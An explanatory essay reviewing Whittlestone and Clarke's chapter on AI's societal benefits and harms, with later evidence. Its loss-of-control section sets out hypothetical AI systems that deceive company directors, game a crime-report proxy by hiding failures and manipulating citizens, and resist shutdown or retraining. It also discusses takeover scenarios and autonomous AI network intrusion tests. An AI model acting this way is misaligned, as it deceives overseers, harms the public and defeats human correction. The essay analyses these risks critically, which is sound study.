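# "AI Challenges for Society and Ethics" by Jess Whittlestone and Sam Clarke

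## The chapter, its authors and the benefits it describes

"AI Challenges for Society and Ethics" surveys how artificial intelligence might affect society and what people could do about it. Jess Whittlestone and Sam Clarke, then researchers at Cambridge, wrote it in 2021 as an introduction to AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use AI. By "AI" they mean systems made with machine learning, where engineers build software by fitting it to data. They describe three kinds of benefit and five kinds of harm (conflict, accidents and attacks, concentrated power, weakened public reasoning, and loss of control to AI systems), without ranking the harms or estimating their probabilities. They argue that people will keep disagreeing about how to weigh these benefits and harms, so governance has to include better ways to foresee impacts and acceptable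 ways to make decisions despite the disagreement, as well as promoting good uses and stopping bad ones.

Whittlestone and Clarke posted a preprint on 22 June 2022. The published version is chapter 2 of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, right after Allan Dafoe's opening overview of the field. Oxford University Press lists 49 chapters in the handbook, in nine sections. It released them online one at a time from 2022 and published the hardback on 19 April 2024.

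Whittlestone and Clarke collected their sources between roughly April and August 2021, when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest language model (a program trained to predict and produce text). They say it works as a chatbot "in limited contexts". ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five months after the preprint. Much of what they wrote about machine-made text, automated programming and persuasion was therefore a forecast based on early prototypes, and it is fair to check it against later events.

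When they wrote the chapter, Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Clarke at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Both then moved closer to policy. Whittlestone became Head of AI Policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, a profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). She also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, papers on rules and tests for the most capable models. Clarke became Strategy Manager at GovAI, according to CSER's *Sam Clarke*.

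### An empirical question and a normative one

The chapter is organised around two questions. The first is empirical: what is AI doing to society, and what will it do? The second is normative (about what people ought to want): what would a beneficial use of AI look like?

Whittlestone and Clarke think the normative question is as hard as the empirical one, and they use privacy as an example. Almost everyone accepts that AI systems should protect privacy, yet most people would presumably give up some amount or kind of it if that helped researchers develop life-saving treatments. The principle doesn't specify how much or which kind. Fairness and autonomy raise the same problem when someone has to apply them to a particular system.

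It is hard to establish even the effects AI is already having. Many are indirect and spread thinly over a large population, so no single person suffers a harm that is easy to trace to a system. The people who could trace these effects often can't get the data. Whittlestone and Clarke mention the claim that recommendation algorithms on social media make politics more polarised, and they note that other researchers dispute it. Only the companies hold the data that would settle the matter, and they have little incentive to analyse or publish it. Testing the software would not help much either, because a test can show that a recommender fails to do what its makers intended, but polarisation could result from one that works exactly as intended. Researchers call this structural harm, meaning that a system changes people's incentives or social conditions for the worse without malfunctioning or being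 misused.

### Near-term and long-term issues

Whittlestone and Clarke sort the harms of AI by kind. Other writers commonly divide them into near-term issues, such as biased software, and long-term issues, such as losing control of systems far more capable than today's. For each kind of harm, Whittlestone and Clarke start with something already happening and then consider where it could lead. On concentrated power, for instance, they start with Clearview AI, which scraped billions of images from websites to build a face search engine and licensed it to more than 600 law enforcement agencies. They then discuss worries about governments using AI to monitor and influence whole populations.

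Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone had already questioned the usual division between near-term and long-term issues in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the two labels conflate at least four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they would be. An issue can seem near-term on one of these and long-term on another. A government's use of facial recognition to track a minority, for example, is a present abuse of existing technology. But if such tools helped a regime suppress all opposition, the consequences could last for generations, though whether they would is very uncertain. A researcher who treats the issue as only near-term or only long-term is therefore likely to miss something.

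Some people doubt that one programme can address both sets of concerns without conflict. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a public statement that talk of hypothetical future minds draws attention away from what companies are doing now. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their argument is that if regulators have limited time, hours spent on speculative disasters leave fewer for real injuries.

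Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. Worry about one kind of harm therefore does not seem to displace worry about the other. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not answer the stronger version of the objection, because research grants and parliamentary time are limited in a way that worry may not be.

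This criticism applies less to the chapter than to most writing about extreme risk, because it covers both synthetic media and concentrated power and begins with present cases. But presenting a documented abuse and a conjecture as one continuous story can make the conjecture seem better supported than it is. Whittlestone and Clarke concede that the damage from AI-made misinformation had so far been "fairly contained", then discuss tools that would coach people in persuading others. Evidence for the existing problem is not evidence for the later one, so readers have to notice where the chapter moves from documented harms to forecasts.

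### The companion survey

In the same year the two authors published a paper, with their names in the other order, that looks only at the far end of these stories. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, asked which effects of AI might still matter to people many generations from now. They borrowed a definition of the far future from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill: everything after some surprisingly distant point, say 100 years on. An impact counts as long-term if it does one of four things:

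- it makes a global catastrophe more or less likely, such as a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people;
- it makes premature human extinction more or less likely;
- it makes it more or less likely that some important feature of the world gets "locked in" for an extremely long time, such as a totalitarian regime;
- it changes in some other lasting way how good the world is, as the elimination of all disease would.

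Clarke and Whittlestone read widely in the literature on AI and society, picked out possible impacts of these four types, grouped them into five areas and then researched each area further. They report no search terms or rule for including a paper, so the chapter is an informed overview of the arguments, not a systematic review. The table gives the main hopes and fears they found in each area, with their verdict.

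| Area | Hopes | Fears | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific progress | Cures, better energy storage, slower ageing | Engineered pathogens; governance that falls behind | Long-term effects likely, but very unclear whether good or bad |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation, more credible commitments | New weapons, unintended escalation | More likely bad than good on the current trajectory |
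| Power and inequality | Growth that reduces poverty | Monopoly, lost wages, entrenched rulers | More extreme concentration is a real possibility |
| Epistemic processes (how a society produces and judges information) | Early warning of epidemics, tools for reasoning | Persuasion tools, falling trust | More reasons for concern than for optimism |
| The values that steer the future | Less wasteful competition, moral progress | AI systems with the wrong goals taking decisions out of human hands | Could go either way |

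The chapter gives no area a favourable verdict, but some of its pessimism may be due to how little has been written about AI's potential benefits. Clarke and Whittlestone say they had particular difficulty finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way, and that nobody had explored its uses for cooperation in much depth. They seem aware that these gaps could skew their survey, since they end by asking for more critical work on the benefits.

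Whether faster science counts as a long-term impact of AI depends on how "long-term impact" is defined. The paper gives four ways in which AI could speed up research: it could make scientists more productive, free other workers to become scientists, produce growth that pays for more science, or automate parts of the scientific process itself. Automation could have the most dramatic effect, because anyone can copy software and run it at all hours. But the authors describe gains in speed as liable to "wash out". If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else probably would have done so soon after, and the world a century later might be no different. Faster science therefore counts as a long-term impact only in special cases, for example if a vaccine arrives in time to stop a catastrophe, or if AI makes possible a discovery that people would never have reached unaided. The authors leave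 open how many breakthroughs would qualify.

The paper also considers stranger possibilities than the chapter does, such as digital people, computer simulations that might be as conscious as we are. Competition already pushes people and nations to give up things they value, but biological people need some minimum of wellbeing to keep competing. Digital people might not, so they could come under pressure to edit their own preferences until they cared only about productivity. In the authors' terms, AI would then have lowered the floor on how valueless the future could become, even though no one had lost control to a machine.

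The handbook chapter contains material that the companion paper lacks, most of it practical. It treats accidents and attacks as a kind of harm in their own right. It also discusses the problem that people with different values will want different things from AI, which the paper mentions only in passing. It makes recommendations, while the paper lists questions for further research. Unlike the paper, the chapter does not include the authors' judgments about the direction of each trend.

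### Three benefits

The first benefit Whittlestone and Clarke describe is better and longer lives. The clearest example is in medicine, where they cite a 2020 study in *Nature* in which an AI system detected breast cancer in mammograms more accurately than radiologists. That study used old scans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) have since provided stronger evidence in the first results of the Swedish MASAI trial, which cover some 80,000 women. They randomly assigned the women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI-supported group had 244 cancers detected, compared with 203 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

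Diagnosis is a harder test than reading one type of image, since a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI first reported such a test of its system MAI-DxO in June 2025, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, but the physicians could not consult outside references. A later study, which Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, let physicians use them. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. In 2025 the figures had been up to 85.5% for the system and about 20% for physicians. The *Science* study also included more typical emergency cases, which the 2025 test had lacked, and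 on those the gap was narrower, at 80% against 47%. On diagnostic skill, Whittlestone and Clarke's optimism looks well founded, perhaps even too cautious. The results don't show that patients would live longer, however. Simulated patients don't forget symptoms, miss appointments or fail to get treatment, and generalists would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist.

The next benefit is a better ability to solve problems that societies share, such as epidemics. Researchers have used machine learning to model the spread of Zika and the virus that causes Covid-19, so that officials could plan sooner. Clarke and Whittlestone hope that better data and more sophisticated systems will let people detect outbreaks much earlier. But they also attribute part of the damage from Covid-19 to people who refused masks and vaccines, probably because they did not trust public health advice. An earlier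 warning does little good if people do not believe it, so the benefit depends on institutions that AI does not provide and, according to Clarke and Whittlestone, may weaken.

The most speculative benefit is moral progress and cooperation. The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose a "Socratic" assistant that would improve its user's moral reasoning but leave the decisions to the user. Clarke and Whittlestone say it would supply empirical evidence for different positions, clarify concepts, help with the logic of arguments and make users aware of their own limitations. They note that Elicit, a research assistant built on GPT-3, had an early tool of this kind, a "bias buster" that tried to identify the cognitive biases at work in a user's dilemma. This benefit could also wash out, so quicker moral progress would matter in the long run mainly if it came before some irreversible decision,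 for example about global institutions.

In an experiment on cooperation, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to act as a mediator. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a political question. The model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them clearer and less biased. Group members' views also tended to converge, and the researchers found the same in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

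This is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI can help people agree. It is weaker evidence of moral progress, since a group can agree on something wrong. The participants also had little at stake, whereas Whittlestone and Clarke care most about cooperation between powerful actors with armies and markets to protect. For those cases they cite other researchers' ideas, such as mechanisms that reward truthful disclosure, or formal languages for writing commitments that each side could rely on, which they imagine being used in nuclear disarmament contracts. They think cooperation, climate change and moral reasoning deserve far more attention as uses of AI than they get. They suggest these uses are neglected because universities often reward theoretical advances over applications, and companies pursue profits, which do not always come from the most socially beneficial work.

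## Conflict, accidents, concentrated power and weakened public reasoning

Whittlestone and Clarke hope AI will help rival states cooperate, but they also think it could make wars more likely and more deadly.

### Conflict

Among weapons, Whittlestone and Clarke are most concerned about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. They cite Zachary Kallenborn's argument that an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm qualifies as a weapon of mass destruction. Such swarms would also be safer to transport and harder to detect than most other weapons of mass destruction. AI could also speed up the design of other weapons, including engineered viruses.

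In the companion survey, Clarke and Whittlestone say they find it hard to tell a plausible story in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe. The two positions are compatible, because a swarm that killed ten thousand people in one city would deserve Kallenborn's label but fall far short of the hundreds of millions of deaths that the survey gives as an example of a global catastrophe. Clarke and Whittlestone worry instead that the spread of these weapons could indirectly raise the risk of a wider disaster.

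Whittlestone and Clarke write that autonomous weapons "may recently have been used in combat for the first time", in Libya. They quote a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, in which investigators describe retreating forces "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM. The investigators add that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The chapter is right to say "may", because the investigators describe what the weapons could do but don't establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target or hit anyone. STM has also denied that the drone attacks without an operator's command.

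Automated decisions could also turn a small clash into a large one before anyone has time to intervene. Whittlestone and Clarke imagine border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on each other, or a prediction system that falsely warns of an imminent attack. They compare this danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms with too little oversight caused a trillion-dollar fall in the American stock market in about 36 minutes.

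Whittlestone and Clarke point out that a flash crash in war would be worse than one in financial markets because no authority stands above the combatants to enforce a failsafe. In 2010 the Chicago exchange paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but nobody can cancel a missile strike. The comparison also makes the danger look closer than it is. Traders had already given algorithms the power to buy and sell, whereas a military flash crash requires governments to hand over the decision to fire, and they have strong reasons not to.

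In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. This supports the claim that automated advice could escalate a crisis, though the models faced no real consequences and may have treated the crises as fiction.

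AI might make war more likely even if humans still make every decision. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, which requires submarines and launchers that the enemy can't find. AI could expose them by improving data collection and analysis. A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken. Clarke and Whittlestone add that cyberattacks might disable nuclear command systems, and that AI could hide where an attack came from, which would make starting one less risky. Countries can also use AI to hide their weapons, so how much it weakens deterrence depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

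### Accidents and attacks

As an example of an attack, the chapter cites Nicolas Papernot and colleagues (2017), who changed an image of a stop sign so slightly that a person would not notice, and a machine learning model classified it as a yield sign. Whittlestone and Clarke infer that someone with stickers or paint could target a driverless car, and that similar attacks on hospital diagnostic tools could put many lives at risk. The experiment alone doesn't establish the risk to cars, because a real car's cameras capture a sign many times from changing distances, and the car may also have the sign on a map. Still, a system can perform well on ordinary inputs and fail on one designed to fool it.

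By 2026 the more pressing worry was AI as the attacker. The best evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network, until April. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the new network took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution cost $168.

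The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the result strengthens the chapter's claim that AI can make society more vulnerable to attack. The chapter's discussion of attacks is about people who exploit weaknesses in AI systems. It leaves out attacks like this one, in which AI systems find the weaknesses in a network that need not contain any AI.

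Whittlestone and Clarke's main fear about accidents is that many machines could fail together. Copies of the same software share the same flaws, so bad weather that makes one driverless car's vision system fail might do the same to thousands at once, affecting road networks and supply chains as well as the people in the cars. They think that if AI came to run large parts of society, several critical systems could fail at the same time and, at the extreme, put civilisation at risk.

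Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis in American cities, is a good test of this argument. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and absent in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which incidents a person would have reported, and they could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which don't disclose their mileage. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 gives a similar figure of 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis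 crash far less than humans* (2026).

An average per mile cannot rule out a rare failure that affects every car, however, and in 2026 Waymo found several flaws that ran through its fleet:

- In May it recalled 3,791 driving systems because the cars might drive into standing water, according to a letter from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026).
- In June it recalled 3,871 because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to a further letter from NHTSA (2026).
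- In November it issued two recalls on the same day, for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each appears to cover all 4,488 cars, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports.

The freeway problem also shows how hard such flaws can be to remove. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later three cars drove into lanes marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred the company from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents since October caused a collision or an injury. Whittlestone and Clarke were right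 that a whole fleet can share a dangerous flaw, but so far this has led to lost service rather than mass casualties. A regulator or company can also take a whole fleet off freeways within days, which nobody can do with bad human drivers.

Whittlestone and Clarke doubt that having a person approve each decision would prevent such accidents, because some systems will act too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check, and companies will be under commercial pressure to deploy them anyway. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed that too many requests can also overwhelm the people who approve them. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but by about 5 pm the requests were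 arriving faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

In a filing to a California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area, though not all of the stops involved dark signals. The company suspended rides shortly before 6 pm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the danger that hundreds of stalled cars could obstruct the emergency response to an earthquake or a fire. During the outage, too many cars needed human checks at once, although each decision was slow and clear enough for a person to check. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars more information about blackouts so that they would need checks less often. Companies will therefore probably rely less on human approval as fleets grow, unless they pay for staff who are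 idle on most days.

Whittlestone and Clarke think competition makes all these risks worse. If developers or nations believe they are in a race, they have a reason to spend less on safety and security to stay ahead. As evidence, they cite journalists, technology companies and American government bodies that often describe AI development as a race. These descriptions don't show that any developer has cut corners. The incentive also varies between industries. Waymo lost access to California's freeways because of its closed-lane incidents, so it has a commercial reason to be careful. If criminals use a language model to break into a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on the hospital. Constantin notes that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November. The launch is compatible with racing, but also with a sincere belief that the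 model's safeguards are good enough.

### Concentrated power

A company with a large market share collects more data and can afford more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems) and more talented researchers. It can then build better products, which increase its share further. Whittlestone and Clarke think this loop entrenches the biggest technology companies, and that a similar one may widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The loop does not always keep newcomers out. OpenAI had a tiny share of any consumer market in 2021 and now competes with Google. But it relied on computing power from Microsoft, so its rise suggests that newcomers can break in if an existing giant pays for it.

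The harms are also unequal. The chapter cites facial recognition software that performs many times worse on darker faces, and an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down applications showing that the candidate was a woman. Whittlestone and Clarke add that marginalised groups are, on average, more exposed to misinformation and manipulative advertising, and less able to pay for benefits such as personalised medicine. Engineers can fix some of this by retraining biased systems on better data. But when a system is used to control people, greater accuracy would leave them worse off. CloudWalk, a supplier to the Chinese government, has marketed facial recognition for picking out "Uighurs, Tibetans and other sensitive groups".

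AI also encourages surveillance, because systems that learn from large amounts of data give companies a reason to collect more of it, often without people's knowledge, as Clearview AI did with photographs. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest that a ruling group could use AI to identify and suppress its opponents for a very long time. They add that automation could also concentrate power. If machines do nearly all the work, most people can no longer earn a living by working, and those who own the machines control the economy.

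Whittlestone and Clarke argue that better robots will replace low-paid manual workers, while language models will automate parts of journalism, creative writing and programming. Those who lose their jobs will compete for work that is hard to automate because it needs social skill or dexterity. This work is already badly paid, and the extra competition will push wages down further. Whittlestone and Clarke expect all this to happen faster than in earlier waves of automation, because a company can copy software instantly and at almost no cost.

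Two large studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about AI's effect on workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found almost no effect on either, and ruled out average changes larger than 2%.

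Both findings could be true, because an average over all workers can hide a loss among beginners, and Danish employers may have adjusted more slowly. The American study supports the chapter's forecast that knowledge work is at risk, but not the rest of the argument. It found a much larger change in hiring than in pay, and it offers no evidence that displaced programmers are crowding into care work or restaurants. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom, may explain part of the decline, although the researchers tried to allow for shocks to individual firms. Both studies also predate the much more capable models of 2026, so the small Danish effect is little reason for reassurance.

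### Public reasoning

Whittlestone and Clarke fear that AI could damage a society's ability to work out what is true and act on it. They start with the disputed claim that social media recommendation systems polarise politics. In a footnote, they cite papers against it, including one in which Levi Boxell and colleagues (2017) found that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who use the internet and social media least.

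Experiments have since tested separately whether feed algorithms and hostile political content affect polarisation, two questions that this debate tended to merge. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, showed thousands of Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of their usual feeds. After three months around the 2020 American election, the users' polarisation had not measurably changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Over ten days during the 2024 campaign, this shifted the feelings of 1,256 participants towards the opposing party by more than two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer of these posts made them warmer.

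So what a feed contains can affect how people feel about their opponents, but switching off the ranking algorithm may not help, since people still follow accounts that post hostile content. Two points is a small change, and nobody knows whether it would last or grow over years of use. Piccardi's method may matter more than the size of the change, because the experiment got around the companies' control of the data by not needing X's cooperation.

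Whittlestone and Clarke worry more about persuasion. If many groups use AI to advance their own ideas, people might split into isolated communities that no longer have enough information in common to argue with one another. Personalised feeds could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Once people know how easy it is to produce convincing falsehoods, they may stop trusting even reliable sources. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that in a pandemic worse than Covid-19, people could exploit that distrust to spread dangerous advice.

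In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) measured how far conversations with language models changed people's political opinions. Across three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims in conversation. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

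Whittlestone and Clarke stress content aimed at the people most likely to be receptive to it, but personalisation turned out to be a minor factor, which weakens that part of the chapter's case. The loss of accuracy is more troubling and strengthens another part, because a campaign that trains a model only to win arguments may get one that misleads people, even if nobody asked it to lie. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a conversation, and a real campaign would first have to get people to listen. Persuasion also isn't always harmful. The chapter mentions a *New York Times* chatbot that helped its users persuade others to get vaccinated against Covid-19.

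## Losing control of the future to AI systems

The last harm in the chapter is loss of control, in which important decisions pass from people to AI systems and people cannot take them back. Whittlestone and Clarke say this concern relies on two assumptions:

- AI will become so capable that automating most of the tasks in the economy, from managing critical infrastructure to running corporations, is both possible and desirable.
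- Despite their best efforts, people may not understand these systems well enough to be sure that the systems pursue what their operators want.

If AI never becomes that capable, it remains a tool for particular jobs. A bad system could still do serious damage, but people would go on making most decisions and keep the skills to replace it. If operators can be sure of their systems, handing over work is like hiring an honest and competent manager. What happens would still depend on what the operators want, but if the operators are a few companies or a dictator, everyone else would have little say.

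Even if both assumptions are true, people might notice a failure and switch the system off. The argument therefore also requires that people come to depend on the systems before they notice what is wrong, and that correcting the problem by then is very difficult or impossible. Whittlestone and Clarke mention this step but don't list it as an assumption. The argument shows only that people could lose control, because a system that nobody fully understands may still behave well.

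It is unclear how much control people have now. Whittlestone and Clarke write that human attempts to shape the world are currently the only goal-directed process influencing the future. In the companion survey, Clarke and Whittlestone add that competition seems to have determined most of history so far, whatever people wanted. For example, Japan largely eliminated firearms and kept a social order dominated by samurai for over 200 years, but had to readopt them in the 1850s to resist Western colonisation. On this view, AI mainly threatens humanity's chance of gaining control in the future.

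### Why training gives no guarantee

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it scores highly on some objective. A high score shows that the system behaved well in training, but many different goals could have produced the same behaviour. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of a system meant to further a company's aims that instead learns to maximise quarterly revenue. While the system has little power, the two goals lead to much the same actions. With more power, it could raise the revenue figure by colluding with auditors and deceiving the company's directors.

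Whittlestone and Clarke think training may produce mistaken goals by default, because a simple goal is easier to learn than the complicated one people intended. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced simpler aims in them, such as getting food. The comparison is limited because engineers can check a system against what they intended and retrain it, while evolution had no intentions. But engineers would need to know what to look for, and when the paper was written, interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

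### The policing example

Both works illustrate the danger with a law enforcement example adapted from a 2019 scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In Clarke and Whittlestone's fuller version, engineers train AI systems to minimise the reported crime rate. This rate is a proxy measure, meaning something measurable that stands in for what people value, which here is less actual crime.

At first, the AI policing systems make better and faster decisions than officers do, and crime falls. The authorities therefore rely on them more and train fewer officers. Anyone who proposes going back to human policing meets the reasonable objection that society can't afford it. Organisations in other sectors also automate to avoid falling behind competitors, and technology companies may lobby against rules that would slow automation.

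As the systems become more sophisticated, they find other ways to lower the number of reports. They hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. These invented figures for one city illustrate how the measure and the goal could part:

| Stage | Crimes reported per year | Crimes committed per year | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Early success | 8,000 | 16,000 | 50% |
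| Growing dependence | 6,000 | 15,000 | 40% |
| Hidden failures | 4,000 | 19,000 | 21% |
| Resistance to correction | 2,000 | 25,000 | 8% |

An official who looks only at reports sees crime fall by 80%, while actual crime has risen by a quarter. By the last stage, any attempt to put people back in charge would make reported crime rise, which the engineers trained the systems to prevent. The systems may therefore resist being shut down or having their objectives changed, even without any hostility to humans.

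The early stages are easy to believe. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that existing crime prediction software has a smaller version of the problem, and police officers under pressure to improve their statistics have sometimes recorded serious crimes as minor ones. The later stages are more speculative, because they require every independent measure of crime to fail as well. Many countries survey households about crimes that victims never reported, and hospitals and insurers keep their own records. In the invented city, a survey would have shown crime rising while reports fell. For the story to continue, AI systems would have to corrupt the surveys too, or officials who benefit from good numbers would have to ignore them, which they could do without advanced AI.

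### Gradual and sudden takeover

In the best-known version of this fear, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a single misaligned system rapidly becomes more intelligent and takes over. Whittlestone and Clarke suggest that a more plausible scenario may be a gradual takeover, in which people don't quite realise they are losing control until society depends almost entirely on AI. They argue for this only briefly, but the policing example shows its appeal, since no system has to surpass all the others and a sensible official might approve each step.

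Developments in 2026 have made the sudden version harder to dismiss. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, now think that a company will probably be able to replace even the best human researchers with AI during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI would then do the research that produces better AI, which is the feedback loop that Bostrom feared.

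Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's evaluators say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Faster research also need not lead to a takeover by one system. If several rival companies speed up together, the gradual loss of control might just happen faster, with less time for anyone to notice how dependent society has become.

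Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the gradual version in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, strikes and protests lose much of their force. Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another, for example when companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to lobby for laws that favour further automation. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control even if every AI system did what its operator wanted.

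When the paper appeared, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that this loss of control is implausible if individual systems reliably follow their users' intentions at little extra cost. He argued that people could ask these systems for advice on where events are heading and act on it. He worries more that a few people would use AI to seize power. The disagreement depends largely on whether people who see the danger could act together. If they can't, even an excellent AI adviser might recommend that its user automate before competitors do, just as Japan's rulers had good reasons to take up guns again.

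States that live off oil depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, so they are a partial test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Many are autocratic, as the argument implies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its citizens' labour less, at least if they are in place beforehand. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army, and full automation would remove that need too.

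### How much of the work AI can do

In 2021 Whittlestone and Clarke saw increasing reason to believe that AI might match humans across a broad range of economically useful tasks "this century", a timeline that now looks cautious. METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

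The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

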